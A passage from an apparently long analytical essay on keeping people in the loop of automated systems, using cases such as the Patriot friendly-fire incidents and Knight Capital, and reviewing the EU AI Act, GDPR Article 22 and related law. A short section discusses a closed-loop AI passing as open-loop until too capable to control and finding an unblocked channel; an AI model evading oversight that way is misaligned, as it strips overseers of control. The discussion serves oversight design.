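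In October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Pulling over was supposed to be the safe response to a collision. A person in the driver's seat would probably have realised that someone might be under the car. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024.

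Driverless car services still have remote staff, who can respond to a car's requests for guidance, although the car still does the driving. This creates the staffing problem described earlier for AI agents. When a power cut in December 2025 put out traffic lights across San Francisco, many of Waymo's cars sent staff requests for confirmation at the same time. The requests formed a backlog, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Stopping usually keeps a car's passengers safe, but many stopped cars can block an ambulance's route.

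### The Patriot missile system

The Patriot, an American air-defence system, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the US Army moved from semi-automatic to automatic mode. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on the system for more than 35 years.

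The logic for the Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, but the Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where it is easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired ballistic missiles that came in too quickly for an operator to take part in each step, so crews switched to automatic. The Army regarded the results as a success and began to rely on the mode, while reducing the crews' training and experience. In 1992, Hawley warned of the risks in a paper, but he could not persuade those responsible to be more cautious.

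During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. They shot down the first, a British Tornado, early on 23 March local time, after the system classified it as a missile that homes in on radar. The Register (2004) reports that Britain's defence ministry linked the loss to a failure in the aircraft's identification system, a transponder that answers coded signals from friendly forces. The ministry also said the troops were inexperienced, relied heavily on technology, and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the aircraft.

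After this, commanders put the launchers on standby so that someone would check again before the system fired. On 2 April, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, meaning only to prepare them. But the system was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as a launcher was ready. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor struck a US Navy F-18, killing the pilot.

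The standby order had put a person back in the loop, and the officer's answer determined whether the system fired. But the officer either didn't know or didn't remember what the answer would do. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to stop the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence department, considered the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or casualties. But they also shot down two coalition aircraft, out of about 41,000 coalition flights in the same 30 days. That is one error per 20,500 flights, but the two aircraft made up nearly a fifth of the 11 engagements that Hawley counts. When real targets are this rare,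 friendly aircraft can make up a large share of engagements even if the rate of mistaken identity is very small.

The board blamed poor identification equipment, weak communication between systems, and a largely automatic operating method that trained operators to trust the software. It recommended more operator control. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had faded.

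After the second loss, the US Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This prevented similar mistakes, but Hawley says it effectively removed the system from combat, because there would often be no time to ask permission to stop a ballistic missile. By luck, no more ballistic missiles arrived. The Army later changed its procedures and training so that crews would question the system's classifications, though Hawley still considered the training too short. He also doubts the value of the official requirement for "positive human control", which in his experience could mean little more than having someone at the console.

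### Knight Capital's trading loss

Traders at stock exchanges once handled each order, but by 2012 brokers' computers were sending most orders automatically. Knight Capital, a US broker, used a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how the program failed. Knight accepted the Commission's order without admitting or denying its findings.

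Before 1 August 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, which still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old code, so orders with that setting started the old code when they reached the eighth server. The old code had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. Knight had moved the counting function elsewhere in 2005 and never retested the old code, which now kept sending orders when it should have stopped.

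In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up when the market opened. But their main monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened and gave no automatic warnings, so staff had to notice any problem themselves. The tool also did not display the limits that applied, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, another system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

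When staff noticed the problem, they had no written procedure for deciding when to disconnect the program. While it continued to trade, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated the old code on those servers too and increased the losses. A person with the power to intervene can do harm if they misunderstand the fault. In this case, disconnecting the program before investigating would have lost the least money.

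The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of failure in November 2010, nearly two years before the loss. The rule requires brokers with direct access to markets to have controls that block orders that exceed set financial limits or appear to be mistakes. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades collected, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop new orders. In October 2013, in the first case the SEC brought under the rule, Knight agreed to pay $12 million and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

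The rule also requires a broker's chief executive to certify each year that the controls comply, so it combines an automatic stop on orders with a named person who is accountable for it. Knight's chief executive had signed such a certificate in March 2012, but Knight did not have the automatic stop. Because of a drafting error that he didn't notice, he had certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

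### What the safer changes had in common

| Case | What people stopped doing | What took over | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor shutdown | Starting the shutdown | Automatic shutdown at fixed limits | Safer for fast faults |
| Collision avoidance | Choosing between the device and the controller | The device's instruction | Probably safer |
| Third crew member | Monitoring aircraft systems full time | Automatic monitoring and two pilots | No sign of a large increase in accidents |
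| One pilot in cruise | Checking each other throughout the flight | No adequate replacement yet | EASA did not recommend it |
| Uber test car | Sharing the work between two operators | One operator with a tablet | A pedestrian died |
| Driverless taxis | Sitting ready to take over | The car's own safe stop and remote staff | Fewer serious crashes in Waymo's data; a serious failure at Cruise |
| Patriot | Authorising each launch | Automatic firing | Successful missile defence, but three friendly aircrew died |
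| Knight Capital | Handling each order | Automatic orders without an effective limit | A loss of more than $460 million |

The changes that worked best involved narrow tasks. A reactor's protection system compares a few measurements with fixed limits, and TCAS mainly chooses between climbing and descending. The Patriot's logic was also designed for a narrow task, but the Army used it in much more crowded skies. Driverless taxis are the main exception, since city driving is a broad task. Their operators limit where the cars may go, but within those areas the cars still have to deal with whatever happens.

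Engineers also had a good idea of how the successful systems could fail. They expect a reactor's sensors to break, so they install several. Uber knew its software was unfinished and relied on the operator to make up for it. But the software made no allowance for pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk, even though its operators routinely encountered them. Knight had not tested what its old code would do if it ran again.

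A safe stopping state also helps, although it is rarely perfect. A reactor still produces heat after the chain reaction stops, initially about 6% or 7% of full power, and needs cooling for a long time. At Chernobyl in 1986, the control rods were designed in a way that could briefly increase power in part of the reactor when they were inserted, and the shutdown probably helped trigger the explosion. An airliner in cruise has no safe stopping state, so somebody or something has to fly it until it lands. This helps explain why removing the second pilot is harder than removing a safety driver.

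A machine with a safe state can still fail badly if it depends on a person to reach it. Uber's car had brakes, and Knight could have disconnected its program, but both companies left this to a person, who was distracted at Uber and unsure what to do at Knight. A reactor shuts down without waiting for anyone. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a machine can reach its safe state by itself when the person does nothing.

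The Patriot missile system is the hardest case because making it wait for permission may let a real missile through, while letting it fire by itself may kill a friendly pilot. Addressing this conflict required better identification of aircraft and different levels of human control over different kinds of target, because a better fallback could not resolve it.

These are only eight cases, and most are well known because something went wrong. Companies and regulators have made many smaller changes that nobody investigated, so the cases can't show how often removing a person causes harm. Technology also improved while people were losing their roles, so it's hard to separate the effects of the two.

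In the successful cases, people moved to slower loops, like the bank manager who approves a range of thresholds in advance. Engineers choose a reactor's shutdown limits, regulators approve them, and operators test the equipment. Applied literally, the strong requirement would make a reactor wait for its operator before shutting down, and would give the pilots at Überlingen a choice that made them less safe.

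## What the law requires and who answers

Legislators have mostly required less than an accountable person in every feedback loop. Their rules cover particular kinds of system or decision, and many require only that a person be able to intervene. The rules also tend to hold the company responsible for the result, regardless of who that person was.

### What overseers must be able to do under the EU AI Act

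Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include systems for hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The article does not cover the bank's card-fraud system, because fraud detection is exempt, but it would cover a system the same bank used to score loan applicants.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives most of the work to the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build oversight measures into the system,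 specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or do both.

As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
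- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

At the bank, a loan officer might know that the system is unreliable for self-employed applicants, notice that it has started to reject nearly all of them, and reverse those decisions. The officer could do all this after the system had sent out the rejections. In most cases, then, a person on the loop is enough for Article 14.

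The 2021 draft of the Act required overseers to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations, as quoted in *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023). The final text lowers the standard to "properly understand". The change is realistic, since nobody fully understands a model with billions of parameters, but regulators and courts will have to decide how much understanding is enough.

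The Act's explanatory recitals, which do not create duties themselves, also call for built-in limits, where appropriate, that the system cannot override, according to a passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Like a reactor's automatic shutdown, such limits do not depend on a person paying attention and pressing a stop button.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

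The protection depends heavily on whether reviewers who check a match "separately" also make unrelated mistakes. If each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If the same resemblance in the same blurred image misleads them both, the figure could be as high as 20%. A second reviewer may also reject a correct match that the first confirmed.

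EU or national law can lift the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the rule disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exception may remove the check where it would be most useful. Article 26 gives weaker protection to people whom the police identify from recordings, by barring police from making a decision that adversely affects someone's legal position based solely on the system's output.

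### Who has to provide the overseer

Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft for placing no direct duty of oversight on organisations that use AI. These organisations only had to follow the provider's instructions, so nobody was responsible for the person and the machine together. The final Act partly corrects this. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months.

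Deployers remain free to organise their own staff, and the article sets no limit on an overseer's workload. A bank could ask one trained loan officer to oversee 2,000 decisions a day and claim to comply, although a regulator might object that the officer lacked the necessary support. McClune (2026) complains in an opinion column, *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, that nobody has specified who the overseer is or how to enforce the duty. This is partly fair, since the Act lists qualities the overseer must have but specifies no job title, rank or minimum training.

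*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers possible checks, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether the oversight works. A checklist can confirm that the loan officer took a course and has a working stop button. To find out whether the officer catches errors, someone would have to test the officer on applications with known answers.

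Regulators can fine a large provider or deployer up to €15 million, or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is more, for breaching these duties. The Act sets no fine for the individual overseer, but *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that if the system causes harm, it will matter how far the overseer followed the instructions. A company under investigation would therefore have a reason to blame its own employee.

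None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the AI Omnibus regulation. National Law Review reports that this postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used for employment and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14.

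### Which loops the Act reaches

Article 14 covers the period when a system is in use and mainly concerns its outputs, so it affects the deciding loop more than the other three.

| Loop | What Articles 14 and 26 require | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Overseers can notice anomalies; a deployer that controls the input data keeps it relevant and representative | Whether overseers have an independent source of evidence or can change what the system records |
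| Deciding | Overseers can override an output or stop the system | Whether the system waits for them, except for remote biometric identification |
| Adaptation | Overseers can monitor the running system and stop it | Whether anyone approves a change before it takes effect |
| Learning | No overseer for training that happens before use | Who approves the data, the objective and the new model |

Other parts of the Act fill some of these gaps. For example, it sets rules on the quality of training data, Article 15(4) covers biased feedback, and Article 43(4) covers planned changes. But a provider can comply with these provisions without putting a person in every cycle.

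### Decisions by a machine alone

An older EU rule applies to certain automated decisions, whatever kind of system makes them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation can make such decisions if the person explicitly consents, if they are necessary for a contract with that person, or if a law authorises them. In the first two cases, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

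Refusing an online loan application is a standard example of a significant effect. A blocked card payment is less clear. Someone who pays with another card has hardly suffered one, but a traveller stranded abroad without money might have.

The word "solely" seems to make the rule easy to avoid by having an employee approve every result. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score from SCHUFA, the German credit agency. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave only a general explanation. It argued that it merely supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

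Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is solely automated, and it has a significant effect. The main dispute was whether a score could be a decision. The Court held that it could if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", even if people were involved.

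The Court also wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank to explain a score that the bank had not calculated. Boardman and Lölfing write in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* that the duty to comply with Article 22 therefore falls on the credit agency. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the Court treated the article as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they never invoke it.

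After this ruling, a formal approval step is a weaker defence, because the Court looked at how much the score determined the result. The Court gave no percentage. A bank that follows the score 99% of the time almost certainly draws strongly on it, but it is unclear whether a bank that follows it 70% of the time does.

The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a wider simplification of digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that an early compromise text between member states had dropped the change. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament would begin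 once the Parliament had agreed its own position. The existing article remained in force in the meantime.

### Looser rules in Britain and a ban in California

Britain has replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection rules took effect in February 2026, an organisation can fully automate a significant decision on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

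A person therefore enters the loop after the decision, and only if someone asks. If a bank automatically rejected 10,000 loan applications and 2% of the applicants objected, its staff would look at only 200 of them. The people who object may also be the most confident applicants, not those with the strongest cases.

The British Act is stricter about rubber-stamping. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, so the rules still apply to the bank if an employee approves every result without thinking.

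California has applied a similar idea to dismissals with its 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone. An earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025, would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If an employer relied mainly on such a system, the bill would have required a human reviewer to gather and consider other relevant information, such as the worker's personnel file.

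A ban of this kind puts a person in the deciding loop for each dismissal, but software may have largely determined the outcome by then. In a warehouse, it might set a worker's targets, assign the shifts and record the missed targets. A reviewer who sees only that record has little reason to disagree with it, so the vetoed bill's duty to gather other information would probably have protected workers better than requiring a signature.

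### Weapons and "appropriate" judgment

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the defence department's Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. Its January 2023 revision requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. In 2018, US officials told other governments that the standard does not require manual control of a weapon, and that people can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use it. A commander who sends a weapon into an area without civilians, and limits its targets and running time, might meet the standard even if the weapon selects each target without human approval. The commander sets the conditions for the deciding loop but isn't a human node in it.

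Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before forces use them. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt when they defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attacks, which is much of what the Patriot does. The department's deputy secretary can also waive the reviews for an urgent military need.

The directive applies more directly to the learning loop than Article 14 does. If machine learning changes how a weapon operates, the department must retest the weapon to check that its safety features still work. But the directive is internal policy, so the department can rewrite it without congressional approval.

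### Accountability from outside the loop

A person can answer for a system without approving anything it does. Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016, works this way. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it.

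In April 2018, TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their money or had other problems. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023, they also fined its former chief information officer £81,620 because he had not made sure that the supplier running the new system was ready. He was fully accountable and had the power to demand better evidence before the move, although the system was not AI and he took no part in its individual transactions.

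For the fraud system, the bank could make a senior manager responsible for all four loops in the same way. This would provide accountability without a human node. It is unclear what counts as reasonable steps when a model changes every week. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain by the end of the year what it expects of senior managers when AI causes harm.

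Sometimes the law holds only the firm responsible. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that a customer could pay the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after travel. It denied liability for the chatbot's answer, and a British Columbia tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

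In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether in a chatbot or on an ordinary page. Moffatt did not have to find out who had built or approved the chatbot, which makes this kind of liability practical for small claims. But nobody at the airline had to explain personally why the chatbot gave a wrong answer.

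### The moral crumple zone

Requiring a named person in a loop can also direct blame at someone who could not have prevented the harm. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies how people work with automated systems, calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as Elish puts it in a passage quoted by Crootof and colleagues. Blaming the operator also shields the people who designed, bought or deployed the system.

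Crootof and colleagues illustrate this with the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which collided with another ship in August 2017, killing ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and allowed steering control to pass between stations without the crew noticing. The screen showed which station was steering, but in very small type. The crew thought they had lost control of the ship, and it turned into the other vessel's path.

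The US Navy charged the captain with homicide, and he later pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of dereliction of duty. The people who developed and introduced the navigation system faced no known consequences. The Navy then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version, although it later decided to replace the touchscreen controls with physical ones.

The outcome of the Uber crash in Arizona was less one-sided. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for a criminal case against Uber. The car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame because she was not watching the road, but she also took blame for Uber's braking design and poor supervision.

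Crootof and colleagues accept that an operator who has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision may deserve responsibility. The strong requirement includes the power to change the outcome, but a company that wants to comply cheaply could give reviewers that power without the other three.

### Regulating the person and the machine together

Crootof and colleagues think regulators are wrong to treat a person as a fix for a faulty algorithm. They call this the MABA-MABA trap, after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Anyone who works from such lists may overlook that a person and a machine together can combine their weaknesses as well as their strengths, or develop new weaknesses, such as confusion when control passes from one to the other.

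Adding people can still help. Michigan used an automated system to detect fraud in unemployment claims, and an audit found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong when nobody reviewed them, compared with 44% when a person did. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and a 44% error rate is still bad. The state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud, but a better detection system might have helped claimants more.

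Crootof and colleagues want regulators to first state what role the person in the loop should serve. They list nine possible roles and say one person may fill several. The checks in the table are examples for a bank that scores loan applicants.

| Role | What the person does | What the bank could check |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixes errors, unusual cases and bias | Error rates with and without the person |
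| Resilience | Takes over or stops the system when it fails | Time to respond in a practice failure |
| Justificatory | Gives reasons for decisions | Whether the reasons match what determined the result |
| Dignitary | Treats the applicant as a person | Whether anyone listened to the applicant |
| Accountability | Bears liability or blame | Whether the person could have changed the result |
| Stand-in | Shows that someone has done something about the risk | Whether the person performs any other role |
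| Friction | Slows the system down | The length and effect of the delay |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a human job in existence | The number of jobs |
| Interface | Helps people use the system | Whether users understand it |

How a regulator should judge the person depends on the person's role. In an example from Crootof and colleagues, a regulator could require a person to approve individual trades to slow down high-frequency trading. That person would succeed by being slow, even if they never corrected a mistake, while someone whose role is to stop a runaway trading program has to be fast. The strong requirement combines correction with accountability and slows the system as a side effect, so a regulator could not judge it by accuracy alone.

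Next, the regulator would look at the setting, including the law that already applies, and then regulate the technology, the person and the organisation together. For police use of facial recognition, for example, Crootof and colleagues suggest setting minimum accuracy standards and testing the software to make sure people can intervene successfully. Police reviewers might need training, regular information about how well the system performs, and enough job security to report problems.

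Incentives can discourage people from using their formal power to overrule an algorithm. Many US states require doctors to consult an algorithm before they prescribe certain painkillers. The company that makes it insists that its score does not replace a doctor's diagnosis, but a doctor who overrules a high-risk score may face prosecution for overprescribing. Training alone would not remove this strong reason to defer to the score.

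Crootof and colleagues point to rules for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as better models than the draft AI Act. Those industries have relatively clear aims, such as preventing crashes and meltdowns, and an authority that can refuse a licence. It is much harder to test whether a person has protected someone's dignity or made a fair decision, and two competent overseers may disagree about what fairness means.

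Crootof and colleagues concede that effective rules for a person in a loop may have to be complex, detailed and "even heavy-handed", and that such rules will not always be worthwhile. They take no general position on whether people or algorithms should make decisions. They suggest that regulators could in some cases serve the same purpose better with risk assessments before a system is in use and performance standards afterwards.

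## Whether every loop needs a person, or only some

Most laws require a person in some loops and let others run without one. Requiring a person in every loop would cost far more, so the stricter rule needs strong arguments. The strongest are that a loop can drift while nobody is watching, that connecting harmless systems can create a new one, and that exceptions tend to spread.

### The case for a person in every loop

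In fraud detection, the true outcome of a payment becomes known 30 to 180 days after the decision, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026). Until then, software can miss a rise in fraud if the payments look the same as before, for example when thieves imitate tourists.

A feedback loop can also make its own errors hard to detect. *ARMS* (2020), a paper on software that manages fraud rules, describes an online merchant with about 14 times as many automatically declined payments as confirmed frauds. It warns that training on those declines creates a feedback loop like the one caused by the bank's false fraud labels. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of such loops, notes that their effects may appear only after a model has been in use for some time.

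The outcomes missing from a system's record are a good reason to make someone responsible for every loop. They are a weaker reason to put a person in every cycle, because someone who has only that record can't see the missing outcomes either.

The argument about connections is that systems that are safe separately can form a loop when connected. Suppose one program reads public posts each night and writes a news digest, and another publishes whatever text it receives. Neither program's output affects its own input. If someone connects them, the digest appears among the posts that the first program reads the next night, so a rumour in Monday's digest can look like new confirmation on Tuesday. Each program could pass its own review, because the loop exists only when they run together. The stricter rule would apply as soon as someone connected them, but someone would still have to notice the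 connection.

Exceptions to human approval can spread in small steps that each look sensible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a system that learns approval settings from its user, so it stops asking for approval of web searches if the user always grants it. This does little harm, but a user who approves everything out of habit could teach the system to stop asking about riskier actions too.

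*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements when agents prove reliable. But an agent can earn a good record on common tasks without showing that it can handle rare ones. The payments company Klarna reported that an AI system did the work of 700 customer-service agents and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with 11 minutes for its staff. Chin and colleagues report that service then became much worse in unusual cases, and Klarna promised to hire people again. So companies do sometimes withdraw an exception to the requirement for a person, but Klarna did so only after customers had received poor service.

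An absolute rule would stop anyone from using a good record to argue for an exemption, but people could still make exceptions unofficially. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea launched a promotion on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many people thought mocked the country's pro-democracy movement. An AI tool allegedly produced the slogan. According to press reports cited by Chin and colleagues, seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, and some signed without opening the attachments. Staff reportedly added the slogan later and never sent it for approval.

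### Objections to restricting closed-loop AI

Gordon Seidoh Worley's *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* lists several problems with restricting AI that changes its behaviour without a person involved. Most of them also apply to requiring an accountable person in every loop.

One problem with requiring a person in every loop is that no system is completely open-loop, because everything a system does affects the world it later observes. Worley replies that engineers can make a system open-loop for practical purposes by having it ignore weak and unexpected signals. This is reasonable, but someone then has to decide how weak a signal must be for the system to ignore it. The strict rule would then cover only loops above a certain size, so it too needs some way of grading loops.

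Worley also concedes that anyone can make a closed loop from two open-loop systems, as in the news digest example. The best reply is to regulate the systems and also require approval before anyone connects two of them. An organisation can do this for its own software. It is much harder when two companies own the systems and neither can see what the other does with its output.

A system may appear to have a feedback loop at one level of detail but not at another. The bank's manager sees one retraining cycle a week, but during that cycle the training software may adjust the model thousands of times, with each adjustment depending on the errors left by the one before. A workable test is whether a system in use can treat the same input differently because of its earlier outputs. By this test, a chatbot that saves notes has a loop even though its parameters are fixed. The weekly retraining counts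 as a single cycle because customers never encounter the intermediate models.

Jordan Reynolds proposed a narrower definition of a closed loop in a comment on the post. The news digest would not meet it, because a rumour can gain strength there without any evaluation of the output.

Worley's most difficult objection is that a closed-loop AI could pass for an open-loop one until it was too capable to control. An inspector who relies on the developer's description would miss this. Developers can reduce the danger by removing the system's means of closing a loop, such as its ability to write to its memory, settings or parameters. Inspectors can check such limits more easily than they can judge a system's intentions. But these limits don't fully answer the objection, because a capable system might find a channel that nobody blocked, as OpenAI's agents did with their message board.

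Even if the restriction works, people will keep improving open-loop systems, which could still become dangerous. Worley accepts this and claims only that the person involved gets a chance to use their judgement before each improvement. The value of that chance depends on whether the person can recognise a dangerous improvement and refuse it. Another objection is that the restriction gains safety by making AI less useful. Worley replies that most AI safety policies do the same, and that governments might accept the loss of usefulness for a small gain in safety.

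Reynolds also raises the practical objection that a general restriction would affect much more than experimental AI. Factories have long run closed loops within limits set by engineers, and many use a method called model predictive control. The controller uses a model of the plant to predict the effects of possible adjustments and chooses the ones that best meet its objectives. It then makes the first adjustment, measures the result and predicts again. Reynolds says self-driving cars, unmanned aircraft and advanced heating systems also use closed loops.

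This is a strong argument against a person in every cycle, but it supports automation only where engineers can set meaningful limits. Plant engineers can measure how far a valve moves and usually know what pressure is safe. Nobody has a comparable measure for a note that a coding agent writes to itself, since a single sentence may change nothing or make the agent skip every test. Reynolds also gives no figures on how often the plants' controllers fail.

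### Placing people according to the task

Li and colleagues propose instead to grade each stage of a task as high, medium or low on four criteria: how far someone can check each output, how long and irreversible the chain of actions is, how much people disagree about the goal, and how much accountability the decision carries. They also describe five tiers and the typical grades for each.

| Tier | Checkable output | Long or irreversible chain | Contested goal | Accountability |
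|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mechanically verifiable | High | Low | Low | Low to medium |
| 2. Statistically auditable | Medium | Medium | Low to medium | Medium |
| 3. Long and open-ended | Low to medium | High | Medium | Medium to high |
| 4. Goal-generating | Not applicable | Medium | High | High |
| 5. Needing an accountable sign-off | Medium | High | Medium to high | High |

People have a different job in each tier:

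1. A program can check every output, as in proof checking or matching payments to bank transfers. People approve the specification and the checking program, and the system may need nobody while it runs. The main danger is a specification that doesn't say what people want.
2. People can check only samples or part of what matters, as in recommendation and classification. They design the audits by choosing the samples, the trusted labels and the kinds of drift to look for.
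3. Errors can spread through a long chain of steps, as with AI agents and self-driving cars. People check the work at intervals and before serious irreversible actions, while automatic safeguards deal with anything too fast for a person.
4. The task is to choose the goal, as with a research agenda or a public policy. The person or institution with authority decides, and AI provides analysis and advice.
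5. The rules that govern the decision require someone to answer for it, as with a medical sign-off or a court judgment. That person signs last, and needs enough evidence, time and power to refuse.

One task can belong to several tiers. For a coding agent, a program can check whether the code compiles (tier 1), while people test samples of its wider behaviour (tier 2) and periodically check long sequences of edits (tier 3). Tier 4 also applies if nobody has decided what the software is for, and tier 5 applies if the law requires someone to sign off before release.

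The scheme uses people's time more sensibly than a rule that requires the same oversight for checking proofs as for surgery. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that the grades are qualitative judgements, and they have not tested whether different people would grade the same task alike. A company that grades its own systems also saves money by choosing a low tier. Tier 5 requires a signature only where governing rules already require an accountable person, so the scheme can reproduce gaps in the law.

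Some proposals reduce the room for judgement by naming the actions that always need approval. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists external messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and deployments. A fixed list is easier to enforce than a grade, but it would treat a €2 payment like a €200,000 one unless someone added a limit. The paper says that how often to ask for approval is an open research question.

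### Who sets the higher goals

Chin and colleagues say an organisation can let AI set lower-level goals, such as the order in which staff handle complaints, if someone checks them before acting on them. Higher-level goals, such as a company's strategy, are harder to check because the results may take years to appear. AI also has fewer examples to learn from because organisations rarely set such goals. Chin and colleagues therefore suggest that AI may need to remain advisory for higher-level goals, providing analysis without proposing the goals.

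This is stricter than tier 4, which allows AI to give advice about goals. It guards against the risk that a board given a finished plan will adopt it without asking what the organisation wanted. Chin and colleagues warn that consulting tools tend to favour what is easy to measure, such as revenue growth and market share. But analysis can also influence the choice. If the bank's directors see how many thefts a lower blocking threshold would prevent, but not how many honest customers it would block, the lower threshold will look better even if no one recommends it.

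### Judging people and machines by the same standard

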